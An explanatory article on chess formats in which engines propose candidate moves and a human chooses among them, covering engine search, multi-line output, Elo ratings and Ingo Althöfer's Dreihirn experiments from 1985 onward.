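# Chess in which a computer proposes the moves and a human chooses among them

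## What does a reader need to know about chess engines and ratings?

In a selection format, a computer supplies one or more candidate moves at every turn, and a person must play one of them. The moves come from an engine, which is software that plays chess by searching ahead and scoring the positions it reaches. The engine or engines that supply the moves make up the proposer, and whoever picks among them is the chooser, usually a person, though a second program can do it. The Other Game and Dreihirn are both selection formats. In Dreihirn (German for "three brains"), devised by Ingo Althöfer, two engines propose one move each and one person chooses. Centaur chess is looser because the human consults engines freely and makes the final decision.

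Since 1985, experiments with selection formats have mainly tested whether the team plays better than its members do alone. Answering that question requires knowing how an engine finds its moves and what a chess rating measures.

### How an engine picks a move

Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* splits an engine into three components: a representation of the board that generates the legal moves, an evaluation function, and a search. The evaluation function turns a position into a number, traditionally in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In the classical version, a knight or bishop counts for 300 to 350, a rook for about 500 and a queen for 850 to 1,000. The program then adjusts the sum for things like mobility, pawn structure and king safety.

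A number of this kind is crude, so the engine looks ahead before it relies on one. Suppose White can play A or B. Black has two replies to A, which lead to positions that score +3 and +5 for White. Black will choose the first, so A is worth +3. If the replies to B lead to +2 and +9, B is worth +2, and White should play A. This method is called minimax. The engine scores the positions at the end of each continuation, assumes that each side picks its own best move, and carries the resulting value back, level by level, to the position on the board (the root of the tree). The line of best play that produces this value is the principal variation. Stockfish, which is among the strongest engines in the world, searches to a depth of one ply, or half-move, then two, then three, and so on, according to its developers' FAQ.

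A typical position offers 30 to 40 legal moves, and a search of every continuation would stall at a depth of eight or ten, so engines skip most of the tree. Alpha-beta pruning skips only continuations that cannot affect the result. In the example, once the program has found the reply that holds B to +2, it can drop B without looking at the other reply, because A already guarantees +3. Regan estimates that this pruning cuts the effective number of moves per ply to about six. Programs also search unpromising moves to a lesser depth or discard them, which brings the number below two but risks missing a good move. Stockfish 15.1 at depth 50 follows about 1.5 moves per ply, and its developers concede that it misses some short checkmates that plain minimax would have found sooner.

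An engine's score for a move is an estimate, and a bad estimate can rank an inferior move first. In such positions, a person who may play only the engine's proposed moves can still improve on the engine by picking a lower-ranked one. The person can also improve on it by exploiting a particular opponent's weaknesses, which the score does not take into account.

Since 2020, neural networks have taken over much of the evaluation. A network learns from examples how to score a position, instead of using a formula that a programmer wrote by hand. Stockfish's network is small enough to run in less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor, so the engine can use it while searching millions of positions. Other engines, such as Leela Chess Zero, use much larger networks that need a graphics card, and a search that can evaluate positions in batches. Stockfish 12 was the first Stockfish release with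 a network. *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, puts it 174 to 217 rating points above Stockfish 11, depending on the set of openings. None of the four releases before Stockfish 12 gained as much as 100 points over its predecessor.

The Stockfish developers now scale the score so that +1.00 corresponds to a 50 per cent chance of winning. They fitted this scale to games Stockfish played against itself. A person who takes over a +1.00 position without the engine has a smaller chance of winning against a strong opponent.

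### A ranked list instead of one move

By default, an engine reports a single best move. Most engines communicate with the on-screen board through a text protocol called the Universal Chess Interface, set out in Meyer-Kahlen's *Description of the universal chess interface (UCI)* (2004). The protocol has a standard option called MultiPV, short for multiple principal variations. The guide *Writing a Universal Chess Interface (UCI) Client in Java* (2021) calls this option "k-best mode" and gives its default value as 1. When the value is set to a higher number k, the engine lists its k highest-scored moves, each with a score and an expected continuation.

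The longer list takes additional search because pruning leaves the engine with an exact value for only the best move. Schüle points out in *What is the algorithm for multivariation mode?* that the search shows only that the other moves are not better. In the example above, B is worth at most +2, but it could be worth −6. To get the other values, Stockfish finds the best move, then searches the remaining moves for the next best, and so on down the list, as a user describes in the forum thread *MutliPV behavior?*.

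The gaps between the engine's scores matter to a chooser as much as the order of the moves. In an example from the chess site Lichess, capturing a knight keeps a large advantage while the second move on the list falls to +0.7, so the choice is easy. If two moves are only five centipawns apart, a chooser who departs from the engine's first choice (an override) loses almost nothing by the engine's estimate.

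In a fixed amount of time, an engine plays worse when it has to list several moves instead of one, because it divides its time among them. *Useful data* reports that in fast games, with a minute per side and 0.6 seconds added per move, Stockfish 15.1 was 97 rating points weaker with two lines than with one. It was 157 points weaker with three lines, 199 with four and 235 with five. When the testers fixed the depth of the search instead, and let the program take as long as it needed, extra lines made it stronger, by 46 points with two lines and 64 with five. So unless it gets more time, a proposer in k-best mode is weaker than the same engine in its normal setting, and the chooser has to make up that deficit before the team gains anything. Dreihirn avoids this loss because each of its engines reports only one move, but it needs two engines.

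### The Elo scale

The points in these measurements are Elo points. The Elo system predicts a score from the difference between two ratings, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. For a player who stands D points above the opponent,

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)).

| D | 10^(−D/400) | Expected score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.562 | 64% |
| 200 | 0.316 | 76% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 91% |

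A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten game points for every one the opponent scores. After an event, a player's rating rises if they scored more than the formula predicted and falls if they scored less. On the scale used by FIDE, the international federation, 2200 is the informal threshold for a master, and a grandmaster needs 2500. Regan counted eleven players who had ever reached 2800.

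The expected score combines wins and draws, which matters a good deal for engines. The Stockfish developers give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner is clearly stronger, but its score is only 58.5 per cent, which corresponds to a rating difference of about 60 points. Top engines of similar strength draw almost every game from a balanced start, so testers often use openings that favour one side, with each engine playing both colours. This widens the rating differences. *Useful data* reports that, at the same speed of play, Stockfish 17 beat Stockfish 14 by 164 points from one such set of openings and by 72 from a more balanced set.

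### Why human and engine ratings do not line up

The formula uses only the rating difference D, so if FIDE added 500 points to everybody's rating, each prediction would stay the same. A rating of 2800 therefore has meaning only among players linked by games, either against each other or through common opponents. Lichess likewise tells its users that ratings compare players within one pool.

Humans and engines form nearly separate rating pools. Regan puts the number of notable human-computer games played under tournament conditions over forty years in the low hundreds, and notes that games between computers "do not connect into the human rating system". The people who run engine lists choose their own anchor ratings. Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and calls his unit the "Celo", for computer Elo, because in his view engine chess has no human or realistic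 Elo numbers. The volunteer testers of CCRL, another engine list, rated the same version 4081 in Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions, in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025). Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates it 3797 in a variant where the two sides start from different shuffles.

One way to avoid this problem is to rate players by their moves instead of their results. Regan compared both sides' moves in famous matches with the evaluations of the engine Rybka 3 and converted the agreement into a rating. For the 2006 match between the program Deep Fritz and the world champion Vladimir Kramnik, he rated Deep Fritz at 2985, with an error margin of 160 points, and Kramnik at 2740, with a margin of 265. By his own account, the method measures similarity to Rybka 3, and it probably stops distinguishing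 players somewhere below 3100, so it cannot rate today's engines.

Engines are clearly stronger than the best human players on any rating scale. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in 1997, a year after losing to him. Several matches in 2002 and 2003 were drawn. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, in the last major match of this kind, and in 2009 an engine running on a mobile phone scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament in Buenos Aires. Engines therefore passed the best humans sometime between 1997 and 2006, well after the first experiments in which a human chose among moves proposed by a computer.

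Pohl rated the latest development version of Stockfish at 3876 in January 2026. Magnus Carlsen led the FIDE list of 1 May 2026 with 2840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). Taken literally, the difference of 1,036 points would give Carlsen about one draw in 200 games, but the two ratings come from separate pools, so it shows only the order of magnitude of the gap. In *CCRL scaling versus human player*, Laskos (2019) offered a rule of thumb for mid-strength engines, which was to multiply differences on an engine list by 0.7 to convert them to the human scale. If the rule held at the top, which is a guess, the gap would still exceed 700 points. The Stockfish developers regard a proper measurement as almost impossible, because a human would have to play the program until he had at least a handful of draws and wins. Stockfish has also been updated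 since Pohl's test, and by September 2026 Banks was listing results for Stockfish 18 and scheduling the first CCRL tests of Stockfish 19.

### Three meanings of "better together"

A claim that a human and an engine are better together can refer to three different comparisons, and writers do not always make clear which they mean.

The easiest test to pass compares the team with the human alone. Suppose a club player rated 2000 teams up with an engine rated 3000, assuming a common scale, and the team performs at 2900. That is 900 points better than the player alone, but his choices have made the team 100 points worse than the engine alone. Almost any selection format with a strong proposer passes this test, even if the chooser picks badly, because the whole gain comes from the engine. Passing therefore shows only that the engine helps the human.

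Playing the team against the same engine alone, or comparing their results, tests the human's choices. The engine playing alone is the same version, with the same time and hardware, in its normal one-line setting, and it plays its own first choice. A human who never overrides the engine can at best equal it. To do better, the human must make overrides that improve the play on average. A team with several engines must be compared with the strongest of them. If the team outplays both that engine and the human alone, it shows synergy, which means a better result than any member achieves alone.

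The strictest comparison sets the team against the best available engine on equal hardware. Only a win under those conditions counts in favour of the human, because a team often has more than a person and one program, and a second computer or a newer program is worth a lot by itself. In a test of 1,000 games in *Useful data*, Stockfish running on eight processor threads beat Stockfish running on one by 476 wins to 3, with 521 draws, a difference of about 179 rating points. At the longer of the project's two standard test speeds, Stockfish 14 needed about 16 times as much time to match Stockfish 17. A Dreihirn team with two computers that defeats one engine on one computer may therefore owe its victory to the second machine.

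All of this takes many games. The Stockfish developers typically need tens of thousands to tell the top engines apart, and no person can play that many serious games. In a 20-game match between equals, with half the games drawn, chance alone can shift the measured rating difference by about 115 points in either direction without the result being statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level.

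## What is the Other Game, and what does the human do in it?

The Other Game is the simplest kind of selection format. On every turn, one engine proposes moves and one person chooses among them.

### One turn, step by step

Suppose a game begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6, and White is playing the Other Game. The engine searches the position in k-best mode, with k set to 3, and proposes 3. Bb5 at +0.30, 3. Bc4 at +0.20 and 3. d4 at +0.15 (scores invented for the example). All three are respectable openings, but the pawn move opens the centre at once, while the bishop moves usually keep it closed for longer. The human compares them and picks one, say 3. d4. After Black replies, the engine searches the new position and proposes three more moves.

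The player could not have chosen 3. Nc3, which is also a good move, because it was not on the list. The engine builds the next list from the position alone, with no record of why the player chose 3. d4. A player who opened the centre to attack may therefore find that none of the three moves on the next list continues the attack.

In ordinary chess a player first has to find the moves worth considering. The grandmaster Alexander Kotov taught players to list these candidate moves and then analyse them one at a time. In the Other Game the engine does the listing, which is a large part of the work for strong players. Medvegy and colleagues (2022) found that experts think of only a few options and often pick the first one that comes to mind. In the Other Game, the human has to judge moves they may never have thought of.

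Candidate chess, a proposal for an online game, uses the same rule. A simple screen shows a board and a row of buttons, one for each of the engine's best N moves. The player presses a button once to see the move on the board and again to send it. Two people agree on N, which might be three or six, and play each other this way. The game is meant for casual play and training. Finding candidates is the harder part of chess, and players who leave it to the engine can practise choosing. Since both sides get their moves from an engine, the result depends mostly on who chooses better.

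The proposal also includes computer opponents that pick from the same N moves. The strongest always takes the engine's first choice, and the weakest picks at random. A random chooser is a useful baseline for any selection format, because a person who cannot outplay it adds nothing by choosing.

### Wayne's thought experiment

The software writer Hillel Wayne describes a related game, though he does not call it the Other Game and gives the human and the computer different jobs. In *Automation vs Augmentation* (2019), an essay in his newsletter Computer Things, he imagines Magnus Carlsen playing Stockfish on a 2018 laptop, a match Carlsen would certainly lose. Wayne then gives him the small advantage of being able to take back his latest move, but no earlier one, as often as he likes. Carlsen first uses this to correct blunders, then finds it more useful for comparing moves. If he is considering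 three, he can play each of them, see how the computer answers, and keep the one that turned out best.

Wayne would design the screen so that Carlsen selects his top N moves, sees N "next-boards" with the computer's reply already on each, and jumps to the one he likes. The human proposes the candidate moves and the computer is his opponent, whereas in the Other Game the computer proposes the candidates and works for the human's side.

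In the next step Carlsen gets unlimited undo. He can follow a line for six moves, go back, and try a different six. He soon has more lines than he can remember, though the computer stores them all. He can replay what he has forgotten, but eventually he starts writing things down. Wayne solves this by drawing the whole history as a branching diagram and letting Carlsen jump to any position in it and continue from there. Ordinary chess sites already offer a modest version of this. Real Life's *Computer Moves* describes using a feature for testing moves to get imagined lines out of the head and onto the screen.

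Wayne concludes that Carlsen is now playing "a fundamentally different game", in which he moves freely among many games of chess while the computer plays only one. The earlier minimax example partly supports this claim. White had to prefer move A there, because a competent opponent would never allow the +9 that move B could lead to. A player with undo doesn't need to assume anything about the reply, because he can play B and see it. If the engine has misjudged the position and allows +9, he keeps B. Otherwise he takes it back and plays A. If the engine always answers the same position in the same way, he is solving something like a maze, looking for one path that ends in a win.

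Undoing moves can lead him to a win only if the engine makes a mistake somewhere or he started with a winning position. He also has to recognise the mistake, which may not become visible until many moves later. *Playing Chess With the Devil* describes a player, Alice, who has this difficulty with a program that is reliable except around one bad position. She cannot tell a won position from a lost one unless the game is nearly over. But she can run the program against itself from any position, and if she starts beyond the bad one, the result is correct. A centaur can do much the same by making a program search more deeply on the moves it has suggested.

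Wayne admits that many chess programs already allow unlimited undo and that people still lose to them. He thinks players also need a better screen and a different way of thinking about the game, but he reports no games in which anyone tried this. He also cites correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and where, he claims, humans with such help "totally outclass computers". Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) contradicts him, at least for centaur chess. According to the post, the human's main job was to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed, and for years engines had been too strong for this to make sense.

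The Other Game changes chess less than Wayne's does. The player no longer searches for candidate moves, but still cannot see the opponent's reply in advance or take a move back, and skill at judging positions matters as much as in ordinary chess.

### How the designs differ

Two related forms of chess, Advanced Chess and hand and brain, are older. Garry Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess in 1998 as a match between two grandmasters who could each consult an engine. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he wrote that he had hoped "to create the highest level of chess ever played". In hand and brain, two partners share one side. The "brain" names a kind of piece, such as a knight, and the "hand" decides which piece of that kind to move and where. Both partners are usually people, but in *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* one partner was an engine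 playing at club level.

| Design | Who proposes | How many moves | Scores shown? | May the human explore lines? | May the human reject every proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other Game | Engine | k, fixed in advance | Optional | Optional | No |
| Candidate chess | Engine | N, by agreement | No | No, only a preview of each move | No |
| Dreihirn | Two engines | One from each | Not fixed by the definition | Not fixed by the definition | No |
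| Advanced Chess | Human and engine | No limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hand and brain | The brain, who names a kind of piece | All legal moves of that kind | No | No | No |
| Wayne's game | Human | N, then no limit | No | Yes, by playing and undoing | Yes |

Players of Advanced Chess often work in the reverse order from the Other Game. They form a plan, enter some candidate moves, and have the engine check them for blunders. Their task comes close to choosing from a list only when the engine rates several moves as equal.

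The number of proposals determines how much of the game is left to the person. A person who gets one proposal only moves the pieces, while one who gets every legal move is playing ordinary chess with the engine's ranking next to the board. According to Althöfer (1997), most chess users of k-best mode set k to 2 or 3, but the moves on such short lists are sometimes too similar to represent different plans. Three retreats of the same bishop, for example, may give the person almost nothing to decide. Althöfer proposed measuring how similar the moves are and dropping those that are too close to another.

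A longer list includes more plans but weakens play, as already described, and it may still not be enough for the human. Althöfer (2003) tested how much having to choose among 20 computer proposals handicaps a strong Go player. The experiments produced an "urgent wish list for interactivity features", so even with a long list the human evidently wanted ways to question the program.

Without the scores, the chooser in the opening example could not distinguish that position, where 3. d4 is only 0.15 of a pawn worse than the top move, from one in which the second and third moves lose a piece. But scores also make it tempting to stop thinking. Hartmann, in *Garry Kasparov Is a Cyborg* (2008), complained of online spectators who copied their engine's evaluation into the chat and refused to analyse the position themselves. A chooser who relies on the scores in this way will always play the top move.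 Hiding the scores does not entirely prevent such reliance on the engine, since a ranked list still shows which move it rates highest unless the program shuffles the moves.

*Visualisations of Candidate Moves in Game Tree Search* (Althöfer, 2019) collects several other ways of displaying an engine's candidate moves, from chess, Go and other board games. Magnus Persson's Go program Valkyria marked each candidate with a circle whose size showed how often the search had visited it. Persson left out the estimated chances of winning because they were unreliable for moves the program had hardly searched and nearly identical for the best ones. Ring of Fire, a program for the game Havannah, coloured its candidates from green to red and always made the best one pure green, however bad it was. A person choosing by colour alone could play only green moves and still lose, with no sign that the position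 was getting worse.

Exploring lines lets the chooser find out what a proposal leads to before playing it. Ring of Fire promised to make the candidates clickable so that users could walk through the search. If the chooser may also enter their own moves and have the engine score them, the only remaining difference from Advanced Chess is that the chooser cannot play those moves.

Having to choose from the list prevents the human from playing a blunder that the engine left off, but the list itself can contain blunders. When a position has only one good move, a three-move list must include two bad ones. If the human could reject every proposal, they could continue a plan that the engine had dropped, but they might also play something worse than anything on the list.

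### Choosing during the game, before it or after it

A person could also give the engine a goal before the game, such as "attack" or "avoid complications", but would then have to say in advance what counts as a complication in positions nobody has seen yet. The person could not write out the right move for every possible position either, because there are far too many. Choosing at each step avoids both problems, because the player can look at the actual position and take the quieter move without having to define quietness.

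A player who never proposes a move can still have a lot of influence on the game, because small choices add up. With three proposals on each of 40 turns, there are 3^40, or about 12 quintillion, possible sequences of choices, though many of them would lead to similar games and the opponent also influences all of them.

The choices also reveal preferences that the player never stated. *The Human at the Console* makes this point about recommender systems, which learn a user's tastes from what the user clicks on and skips. Similarly, the operator of candidate chess would collect the choices of players at each level and train a program to choose as they do, which could make any engine feel more like a human opponent.

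Someone reviewing a finished game knows how it turned out and can go straight to the few turns that decided the result, but can no longer change it. A human choosing moves during play can still prevent a mistake, but has to pay attention on every turn, including the many that matter little.

Being able to intervene only now and then can give a human little control. In *The Queen's Dilemma*, a human and an AI partner play on the same side, and the human may move only the queen, and only after rolling a six. The AI moves on all other turns. If the human tells it to put winning above everything else, it might arrange the other pieces so that the queen has little room to do harm. The human would still have the right to move the queen, but that right would lose most of its value. In the Other Game, the engine cannot play a move without the human, but it decides which moves the human can choose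 from.

Choosing takes time. The early Advanced Chess events allowed each player 60 minutes for a game, which over 40 moves is 90 seconds per turn, or 30 seconds for each of three proposals, including the engine's search. Candidate chess adds a delay because both players' engines must search equally deep to keep the contest fair, so both players wait for the slower device.

How much attention the human needs depends on which moves are on the list. Salant and Spenkuch (2025) studied how people choose among chess moves that are hard to evaluate, using rated Lichess games from January 2013 to August 2020. According to *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, players tended to pick simple moves over complex ones of equal value, and they made more errors when complex moves formed a larger share of their options. The number of moves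 seems to matter less. In an earlier version of the work, Salant and Spenkuch found no evidence of choice overload after accounting for the quality of the available moves.

These players chose among all legal moves, without an engine's list, so the results apply only partly here. But they suggest that cutting the options from 35 to three may save less effort than it seems to, if the remaining three are the hard ones. The pattern also fits what economists call satisficing, which is accepting the first option that seems good enough instead of comparing them all. A satisficer who reads a ranked list from the top will usually play the engine's first choice.

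Deep Chess, a forum proposal in *Is there a version of chess like this*, reduces the human's burden by asking for a choice only when several moves tie for the engine's highest score. When one move scores highest, the program plays it automatically. The human decides nothing on those turns, although the proposal's inventor writes that "humans make the decisions" however advanced the engines become. The human can influence the style of the game and break ties well or badly, but cannot correct an engine that ranks the wrong move first.

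## What happened when a person could play only the moves that engines proposed?

Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician who had played tournament chess for ten years, wanted to write a program that would beat the world champion. He concluded that he would probably never produce more than an average one, so he created Dreihirn instead. Althöfer (1985), in *The "Dreihirn"*, a report for the magazine Computerschach & Spiele, describes taking two ordinary chess computers and adding the plan he thought they lacked.

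Althöfer got the idea from a match played the previous year. David Levy, an international master (the title below grandmaster), had played four games against Cray Blitz, then the computer world champion. Levy kept the positions closed and did very little. The program had nothing to calculate and made aimless moves until it had weakened its own position, and Levy won easily. Althöfer thought the program would have done much better if somebody had given its play a direction during these phases.

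Althöfer modelled the division of labour on architectural competitions. When a city wants a football stadium, architects submit designs and a jury picks one. In chess, programs would propose moves free of gross tactical errors, which an opponent can punish at once, and the jury would choose among them on long-term, positional grounds. Althöfer wanted a program to serve as the jury eventually, but he did not know what criteria to give it, so he chose the moves himself in the meantime.

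### The rules and the first 20 games

On every turn, the chooser entered the position into both computers, let them calculate and stopped them. If they gave the same move, he had to play it.

As the chooser, Althöfer also decided how long the machines searched. He set both to their longest analysis level and stopped them when he saw fit, early in quiet positions and late in tactical ones. In this first trial he did not look at their candidate moves before stopping them, so he could not wait for a move he liked. But search time affects how well an engine plays, so any gain from Dreihirn reflects his timing as well as his choice of moves.

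Althöfer used two small, mid-priced computers, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, whose programs differed enough to disagree often. Eight club players from Lippe, a small region in north-western Germany, each played two games against the team at tournament speed. Those with the best score played two more, and the winner received prize money. Dreihirn won 7 of the 20 games and lost 13. There were no draws, perhaps partly because Althöfer, by his own account, always chose the sharper of two moves.

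Whittington's forum post *AEGON news 2* (1996), which lists Dreihirn's results over eleven years, gives the team a performance rating of 1720 for this trial, meaning the rating that would have predicted its score. It rates each machine at 1500 and Althöfer at 1900 to 1950. The team's score of 35 per cent corresponds to a rating about 108 points below its opponents' average, so the club players must have averaged about 1830. Either Mephisto alone would probably have scored two or three points in 20 games against them, and Althöfer alone 12 or 13.

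The team therefore played about 220 rating points better than its engines and 200 points worse than Althöfer, who chose the moves. This was a large improvement on the engines but not synergy, because Althöfer would have scored more playing alone.

### The game against Axel Boldt

Althöfer published both machines' proposals for every move of one game, the last of the tournament, in which Dreihirn had White against Axel Boldt. The machines proposed different moves on 21 of the 33 turns, and Althöfer played Mephisto II's move on 13 of them and Mephisto III's on 8. He later found that engines of equal strength usually proposed different moves in about 40 per cent of positions.

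| Turn | Mephisto II | Mephisto III | Played |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 9 | b3 | e5 | b3 |
| 10 | e5 | e5 | e5 |
| 13 | Nxc6 | Na4 | Nxc6 |
| 25 | Qxh6 | Nf6+ | Qxh6 |
| 28 | Nac4 | Qh4 | Nac4 |
| 29 | Nxc4 | Bc5 | Bc5 |

On turn 9, Mephisto III proposed pushing the central pawn to e5, where it would attack a knight, and Mephisto II proposed a quiet pawn move on the other wing. Althöfer picked the quiet move, although he said he liked sharp ones. On the next turn both machines proposed the push, so he had to play it after all.

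Four turns into the resulting fight, a black pawn attacked one of White's knights. Mephisto III proposed retreating it. Mephisto II proposed leaving it there and taking a pawn with the other knight, a capture that also attacked Black's queen. Althöfer took the pawn, and ten turns later White was two pawns ahead in what he considered a winning position.

His own analysis afterwards showed that he could have won directly on turn 25 by moving the rook from a1 to e1. One engine proposed taking a third pawn with the queen and the other proposed a knight check, so the rules did not allow him to play the rook move, whether or not he saw it.

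On turn 28, the proposals included a good enough move, but Althöfer passed it over. Black had aimed a rook and a bishop at the pawn on g2, in front of White's king. Mephisto III proposed bringing the queen back to h4, which Althöfer thought would have left the position unclear. Mephisto II proposed moving a knight to c4. Althöfer chose the knight move, and Boldt captured the knight with his queen. White could take the queen, but then Black's rook would capture on g2 with check, and mate would follow. Althöfer writes that he had missed the sacrifice completely.

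One turn later, Mephisto II still failed to detect the danger and proposed taking the queen. Althöfer instead chose the other machine's bishop move, which avoided the immediate mate, and resigned on turn 33. The engines were meant to prevent tactical accidents, but machines of this strength did not look far enough ahead to do so, and in this game one of them proposed the losing move.

The report ends with a list of further uses. Two people could each play with the same pair of machines, and the result would show which person understood chess better. A beginner could learn by seeing the result of each choice. Althöfer also thought that choosing was less of a strain than playing, yet did not reduce the person to an operator. He wondered whether Levy would have good chances against a grandmaster if he could choose between the moves proposed by Cray Blitz and Belle, another leading program.

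### Stronger engines, stronger opponents

Althöfer repeated the experiment with better machines as they came on the market. The first five columns of the table below are from Whittington, and the last is the team's performance rating minus the stronger engine's rating.

| Year | Engines | Opponents | Games | Team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1985 | 1500, 1500 | Club players | 20 | 1720 | 220 |
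| 1987 | 1800, 1800 | Strong club players | 20 | 2100 | 300 |
| 1989 | 1960, 2090 | International master, 2400 | 8 | 2250 | 160 |
| 1992 | 2230, 2260 | Masters and computers | 25 | 2500 | 240 |
| 1993 | 2250, 2260 | Humans, AEGON tournament | 6 | 2400 | 140 |
| 1994 | 2230, 2260 | Clodra tournament | 6 | 2550 | 290 |
| 1995 | 2450, 2390 | Grandmaster Lutz, 2575 | 8 | 2525 | 75 |

Althöfer's own rating hardly changed in these years, but by 1989 both engines were stronger than he was, and by 1995 the better one was about 500 points stronger. From 1987 on, the team performed better than both engines and its chooser in every trial. If the ratings can be trusted, this is synergy, and most of it came from a chooser who was weaker than both engines.

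The team's high performance ratings still imply that it lost both matches, though by less than its engines would have been expected to. A performance of 2250 against an international master rated 2400 corresponds to about 2½ points out of 8, and 2525 against Lutz to about 3½.

In 1992 Althöfer played a ten-game match against Zugzwang, a program from the University of Paderborn that ran on 256 processors. It was Dreihirn's first match against a computer, and Althöfer reports seven wins, a draw and two losses. His plan was to choose openings and moves that kept the position closed, which left Zugzwang little to calculate. Levy had beaten Cray Blitz the same way, but Althöfer also had two engines checking the moves for blunders.

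The method worked as long as he could keep the position closed. In one of the losses, Zugzwang's queen came out on move 11, and he realised that he would not be able to do so. Two moves later he advanced his central pawn to e4, which opened the position and was "probably" a big blunder, and Zugzwang outcalculated his machines from there. The ten games took three days and left him exhausted, although in 1985 he had thought that choosing was less of a strain.

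AEGON was a series of tournaments in the Netherlands that The Independent called "Man v Machine". Dreihirn played six games there in 1993 and had one of its weaker results, a performance rating of 2400. Althöfer returned in 1996 with M-Chess Pro 5 and Rebel 7 on two slow notebook computers, and by his own account the tournament went terribly. By then he was looking at the engines' scores and expected continuations before he chose, but he had not practised with M-Chess and could not tell what its scores meant. A score of +0.5 from one program may correspond to +1.0 from another, so a person who compares the two directly will keep favouring the engine that gives higher scores.

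According to Althöfer, the Clodra tournament of November 1994 had three human players rated between 1800 and 2200, three amateur programs, five commercial programs and Dreihirn. One of the commercial programs was an illegal copy of somebody else's. The owners of the commercial programs made so much noise that they disturbed the few participants who had to think about their moves.

In the third round, Dreihirn got a very bad position against an amateur program called Schach 3.0. Althöfer believed most chess computers would have lost it. He picked two modest kingside pawn moves, h3 on move 30 and h4 on move 35, which prepared a counterattack. When Black retreated a knight to the wrong square on move 42, the attack broke through, and any average program could have won from there.

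Whittington's post describes the Clodra opponents as human, but the tournament had only three humans and seven rounds, so at least half of the six games he counts were probably against programs. The performance of 2550, the highest in the table, is therefore based on both human and computer ratings.

### One engine with two moves, and two engines with lists

The 1985 report had already expressed a wish for a chess computer that gave several candidate moves instead of one. Once commercial programs offered this feature, called k-best mode, a team no longer needed two machines. In 1996 Althöfer played with Fritz 4 set to show its two best moves, and called the team "Double-Fritz with Boss", with himself as the boss. Chessprogramming wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* lists his October 1996 article on the team, and a 1997 article with a title about a "symbiosis of man and machine" beating Grandmaster Timoshchenko.

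A single engine that proposes two moves has to divide its time between them, and users of computer chess forums noticed this disadvantage at once. *Multi-Fritz with Boss versus IM R. Vasquez* (Althöfer, 1999) describes a four-game match that Althöfer was playing in Santiago against the second-ranked player in Chile, using Fritz 5 in k-best mode on his host's only computer. Uri Blass, another forum member, objected that in this mode the program might miss a strong third move that it would have found at full speed. He suggested running Fritz normally and asking for a second move only when the chooser disliked the first. Althöfer agreed that Fritz would sometimes miss such moves, and invited Blass to try his version and report the results.

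Under Blass's proposal, the chooser has to reject the engine's first move before seeing its second, so a person who finds the first move acceptable will never learn whether the second would have suited the plan better.

List-3-Hirn combines the two approaches. Two engines each list their three best moves, and the human picks from both lists, which together contain three to six different moves. Althöfer (1998) reports that this team beat Grandmaster Arthur Yusupov 5 to 3 in shuffle chess, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order.

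The Yusupov match was Althöfer's best-known result, and shuffle chess probably helped him. A grandmaster knows thousands of opening moves by heart, and a shuffled start makes them useless. Althöfer acknowledged this two years later, writing that top-level chess was impossible without hard preparation but that shuffle chess was different, and citing the match as an example. In Santiago he played ordinary chess and had to rely on opening files more than a year old. Vasquez had prepared by taking home Althöfer's book about the Dreihirn experiments for a night and replaying the games.

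### Are the 200 points real?

Althöfer has claimed for decades that a person choosing among engines' moves can improve on the engines' play. Althöfer (2015), in *Intelligent Game Play by Robots*, writes that the experiments of 1985 to 1997 showed a gain of 200 rating points "for a wide range of computer strengths and opponents". In the abstract for an experiment in 2000 that paired a grandmaster with a slow computer, Althöfer says that an amateur can improve much stronger programs by more than one class, or 200 points. *Multiple Choice Systems for Decision Support*, an abstract on the same approach, says that amateurs with commercial software reached world-class level.

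On average, the results in the table support his view. Weighted by the number of games, the team performed 224 points above its stronger engine. Chance could shift an average over 93 games by perhaps 55 points either way, so luck alone does not explain the gain.

The separate rows are much less reliable. In an eight-game match between equals, with half the games drawn, chance can move the measured difference by about 185 points in either direction. The gain was 300 points with engines rated 1800 and only 75 with the strongest pair. A chooser may contribute less as engines improve, but the difference could also be due to chance. The 5–3 win over Yusupov corresponds to playing 89 points better than he did, which is within the same margin, so a somewhat weaker team could have achieved it by luck. The table also leaves out the bad AEGON tournament of 1996, for which Whittington had no rating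 yet, and this inflates the average.

More games of the same kind would not remove the other doubts, such as whether the ratings are comparable. The team's performance is on the human rating scale because most of its opponents were people, but Althöfer took his engines' ratings from the rating list of the SSDF, a Swedish group that tests chess computers mainly against each other. If that list rated his machines 100 points lower than their results against people would have, half of the claimed gain disappears.

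Althöfer was the chooser in every trial in the table. His rating was that of a good club player, but he had spent years learning how chess computers behave, and his failure with an unfamiliar program in 1996 suggests that this knowledge mattered. According to a passage from his website, which a forum user later copied into *Double Stockfish with CCC as Boss vs. Houdini 3 Match*, the gain is 200 points, plus or minus 50, and should hold for other choosers of average club strength. The trials provide no evidence about other choosers. In 1985 Althöfer suggested that two people play each other with identical pairs of machines, which would have been a good way to find out how much choosers differ.

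A small experiment by Althöfer helps to rule out the second engine as the main source of Dreihirn's extra strength. In 1988 he let a coin choose between the moves of two chess computers, Mephisto Rebel 5 and Novag Forte A. This combination drew 8–8 with the Mephisto playing alone and beat the Novag 8½–7½. Althöfer had expected random switching to weaken play, but it neither hurt nor helped measurably. With 32 games, the experiment could have missed a gain or loss of up to about 90 rating points, but it would almost certainly have shown a gain of 200. So if Dreihirn really was 200 points stronger than its engines, most of the difference must have come from the person's choices and his control of the clock.

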